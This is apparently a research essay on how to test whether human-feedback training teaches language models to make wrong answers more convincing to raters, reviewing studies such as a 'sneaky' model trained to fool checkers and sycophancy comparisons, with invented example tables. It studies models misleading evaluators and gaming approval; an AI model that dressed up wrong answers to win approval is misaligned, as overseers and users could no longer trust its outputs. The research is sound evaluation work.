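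According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that cut-off text and limited information are part of realistic human evaluation, and that judges in earlier research also lacked the full text. The team also argued that popular training software commonly cuts text, and that people with limited time can't check long passages. Chandna and colleagues answer that the earlier judges had other information for assessing arguments. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but think the study probably exaggerates the effect.

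The reply is reasonable about hurried raters, but a rater with three minutes and the full passage can still look up a quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do. The reading results are therefore evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it. They don't show how large the effect would be in a pipeline without these faults. The programming result is stronger evidence, though it comes from ten raters and simulated approval.

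Despite these faults, a developer can still use the design of the human comparison if the training gives the model and the reward enough information. The design includes the same base model, fixed questions, blinded raters, items where both answers are wrong, and a control trained on verified answers.

The faulty set-up also illustrates how difficulty can encourage persuasion. Cutting the stories made most questions impossible to answer, so the model could earn more reward mainly by making its arguments sound better. Problems far beyond a model's ability might have the same effect, even with complete inputs.

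As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human study with a corrected set-up. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a related before-and-after comparison, reports that human-feedback training raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased all four kinds of misleading language it measured, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims. Together, these results fit the persuasion explanation, but neither shows how often people approved wrong answers.

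Later training can make a model more or less sycophantic. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two Meta releases, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have the same base weights but different later training. Sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with something false, fell about tenfold in the newer release. In another pair, it rose 3.6-fold from Mistral-7B to the preference-trained Zephyr-7B. Developers could use existing pairs like these as a test, and would only need to add blinded human verdicts on both models' wrong answers.

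### Varying the amount of optimization

If training on approval causes persuasion, more of that training should usually cause more persuasion. A developer can save several versions of a model during training and have raters judge them all on the same items, in random order. A steady rise in *f* across these versions would be harder to attribute to one unusual version than a single before-and-after difference would be.

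Best-of-*N* sampling can vary the amount of optimization with less compute. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes drawing *N* candidate answers from the base model, scoring them with the reward model and returning one with the highest score. Setting *N* to 1 means no optimization, and larger values mean more. The base model never changes, so it can't have become more capable.

In the invented example below, a model's answers to one question are right 20% of the time, obviously wrong 60% and convincingly wrong 20%. Raters approve all but the obviously wrong answers. The table compares two ways of choosing among four candidate answers, by how good they look and by checking them against the verified answer.

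| | Right | Obviously wrong | Convincingly wrong | *f* | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 20% | 60% | 20% | 25% | 20 |
| Best-looking of four | 43.5% | 13% | 43.5% | 77% | 43.5 |
| Right answer, if any, among four | 59% | 30.7% | 10.2% | 25% | 10.2 |

Choosing by appearance returns an obviously wrong answer only when all four candidates are obviously wrong, which happens 13% of the time. Half of the remaining answers are right and half are convincingly wrong. Correctness more than doubles, but so does the approval–correctness gap. Choosing by the verified answer raises correctness further and leaves *f* unchanged, because it doesn't favour one kind of wrong answer over another.

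Across many questions, even choosing by the verified answer could raise the overall *f*, through the same selection effect that occurs between releases. The developer should therefore compare *f* on the same questions at every value of *N*.

The closest study with human judges that compares different amounts of training is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school-level mathematics problems and rewarded it only for reaching the right final answer. People then had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The solutions came from the start of training and from after 3,000 and 7,000 steps, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

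In Kirchner and colleagues' study, raters became slower and less accurate as training progressed, especially on questions that the model couldn't reliably solve. The solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The training did not reward approval, so a rise in rating mistakes during training isn't enough to establish learned persuasion. The study also reports overall accuracy, which can fall when raters reject more right answers or approve more wrong ones.

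Kirchner and colleagues also came closer to testing persuasion when they trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that a smaller AI checker would accept. They did this in repeated rounds, retraining the checker as well. People's accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, which suggests that tricks learned against an AI checker can also work on people. But this result comes from a pilot with ten raters who saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected it. Showing the rounds in random order would solve this problem, but a larger study of human false approval at several levels of approval training still seems to be missing.

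### Training matched models on different targets

Training a matched pair of models isolates the effect of the reward. The developer trains two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, rewarding one for approval and the other for verified correctness. Wen and colleagues' control is the best available example with human raters.

Suppose *f* on a fixed set of questions is 30% before training, 50% after training on approval and 38% after training on verified answers. Eight points of the 20-point rise might come from training in general, and the other 12 from rewarding approval. This assumes that approval training would also cause any change that training on verified answers makes in how convincing errors are.

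Both human studies give reasons to doubt that assumption. Wen and colleagues' reading control wrote poor explanations that left raters unsure, and the answers from Kirchner and colleagues' mathematics model became hard to follow. If raters reject answers they can't follow, *f* for the control might fall to 25%, and the effect of rewarding approval would appear to be 25 points instead of 12. If they approve such answers, the effect would appear smaller than it is.

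It could help to train a third copy of the model to give answers that are both correct and easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues trained such a "helpful" model by rewarding correct solutions that the AI checker rated as convincing. By the end of training, its solutions were as easy for people to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. It was less accurate than the model trained only on correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. Rewarding a model for convincing a checker can therefore make checking more reliable, as long as the reward also depends on correctness.

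The copies may also end up differing in capability. In the invented example, the control might solve more problems, and its remaining errors might be subtler, which would raise its *f*. The developer can compare saved versions with similar correctness and use only problems that both get wrong, but even equally accurate models may make different mistakes on the same problem.

No 2025–26 study seems to improve on Wen and colleagues' control by training matched models on human approval and verified correctness, then measuring how often people approve wrong answers. A better study would need complete inputs, a control model whose training encouraged clear explanations, and more than ten programming raters.

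### Rewriting answers in one plain style

Some of a release's persuasive power may come from presentation, such as confident wording or neat formatting. To measure this, a developer can rewrite both releases' answers in the same plain style, keeping every claim and mistake. One group of raters then judges the originals and another judges the plain versions.

| | Old release, *f* | New release, *f* | Rise (points) |
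|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 40% | 55% | 15 |
| Plain versions | 38% | 43% | 5 |

In this invented example, presentation accounts for 10 of the 15 points. The other five could come from subtler errors or from persuasive content, such as a made-up statistic, which can mislead even in plain prose. The 10 points don't have to come from training on approval, because a developer might have taught the model to use headings and bold text for readability. The test shows what makes an answer persuasive but not how the model learned to write that way, so it works best alongside a before-and-after comparison.

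*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment close to this design. Participants saw an AI system's predictions either alone or with an explanation written by a language model. They relied on the predictions more with an explanation, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Overall accuracy did not change meaningfully. However, adding an explanation changes more than style, and the experiment compared kinds of explanation, not successive model releases.

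Preference arenas adjust for style statistically instead of rewriting answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed arena. Their model predicts which answer wins from the identities of the two AI models and from differences in presentation. After accounting for length, language and formatting, they found that a standard-sized difference in the use of bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, and a similar difference in the variety of vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds.

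Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but the adjusted ranking was not clearly a better guide to capability. After adjustment for formatting alone, the ranking agreed slightly less well with each of the seven capability benchmarks, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. Better models may also present their answers more clearly, in which case adjusting for style removes some of the difference in quality. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating these possibilities requires an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed.

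*MedArena* (2026) applies a similar adjustment to clinicians' preferences and also controls for whether an answer contains citations. Citations are hard to classify as style or substance, because a real citation helps a rater check a claim, while an invented one only makes the claim look checked. Controlling for the presence of citations treats both the same way.

Style can also undermine blinding. *Style over Substance* (2026) found that the style of AI-written descriptions of emotion revealed which system had written them. A simple rule based on each system's past win rate matched people's preferences on 66% of pairs. Raters may have recognised the systems, or some systems may have written better descriptions. So if *f* rises for the original answers but not for the plain ones, raters may be responding to persuasive writing, recognising the release, or both.

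A language model that rewrites the answers might correct an error, add a new one or make a cautious claim sound certain. The developer should verify the answers again after rewriting and check whether their tone has changed. For the second check, the developer could use the procedure in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), in which 129 people compared human-written scientific findings with AI-written versions of the same claims and said which sounded more confident. Using it on both releases would show whether rewriting had changed the tone of one release's answers more than the other's.

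Programs and proofs are harder to rewrite, because their structure is part of the answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains a separate "translator" to turn another model's solution into a form that is easier to check, without changing that model. The paper leaves human evaluation to future work, so the translations may not make errors easier for people to find. For this test, a translator would also have to preserve wrong solutions as faithfully as right ones.

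### Giving raters more time

To test whether a rise in *f* depends on hurried checking, the developer randomly assigns raters to a short or a long time limit and gives both groups the same answers from before and after human-feedback training. If the rise disappears under the long limit, it depends on hurried checking.

Wen and colleagues' reading task would be a good place to start. Its passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Raters had a three-minute limit and used all of it for both models, so more time might well have changed their verdicts. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, and they suggest further research with raters of different ability.

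Suppose *f* rises from 41% to 65% between the two models when raters have three minutes, but only from 20% to 24% when they have 30 minutes. Most of the rise would then depend on the short limit. If *f* instead rose from 20% to 44% with the 30-minute limit, the extra time would have helped raters judge both models' answers without reducing the difference between them.

Neither result separates persuasion from subtle errors, because raters may need extra time either to see through a misleading argument or to find a small mistake in an honest one. The developer can distinguish the two by combining the time limits with the plain rewrites. If raters quickly catch an error in the plain version but need much longer with the original, the error is easy to see and the original's presentation hides it.

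Recent research supports parts of this test. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people were better at evaluating the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of information when they had enough time. Among people with enough time, those with continuous access to a language model scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without access. The experiment measured critical thinking, not approval of wrong answers. No published study seems to have varied raters' time while measuring *f* before and after human-feedback training.

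Longer answers complicate tests with fixed time limits. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) studied how the length of AI answers affected people's ability to find errors, but longer answers also took longer to read, so the study could not separate the effect of length from that of reading time. If human-feedback training makes answers longer, a three-minute limit leaves raters less time for checking after training. The developer could start the clock after the rater has read the answer, or record reading and checking time separately.

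Extra help can change the results as much as extra time. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct, using a PDF, a selection of top-ranked passages, or support from a language model. Those with language model support caught significantly fewer wrong answers than the other two groups. Raters in both time groups should therefore have the same tools, and a developer who wants more careful checking should be wary of providing another model's explanation.

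### Looking for a rise on easy items

If rising difficulty explains the gap, *f* should change little on items where raters can check answers reliably. A clear rise on those items would be evidence that something about the answers had changed. The developer should choose the items by how hard answers are to check, not by how hard the problems are to solve, for example by keeping those on which raters approve very few wrong answers from unrelated models.

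The main obstacle is that capable models rarely get easy items wrong, so the both-wrong set contains few of them. The developer can collect more errors by asking each question repeatedly. A release that is wrong 5% of the time on a question has about a 95% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in 60 attempts. Every attempt can be checked against the same verified answer, so this takes much less work than writing new questions.

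Suppose the developer collects 400 wrong answers from each release and finds that *f* has risen from 20% to 30%. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error would be about 3 points, so the rise would be clear. But many of the answers would share a question and perhaps a mistake, so the developer should limit how many come from any one item. Errors that appear once in 60 attempts may also be unusual, so the result should not be taken as typical of what users see.

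Published studies offer little evidence on this test. Wen and colleagues report *f* only for whole sets of questions, not by difficulty. Kirchner and colleagues divide their results by how often the model solved each question, and rater accuracy fell most on the questions the model couldn't reliably solve. They rewarded correctness in training, but persuasion might follow a similar pattern, since the incentive to look right is also strongest on those questions. A rise on easy items would therefore count strongly against the difficulty explanation, but persuasion could still be occurring on hard items without one.
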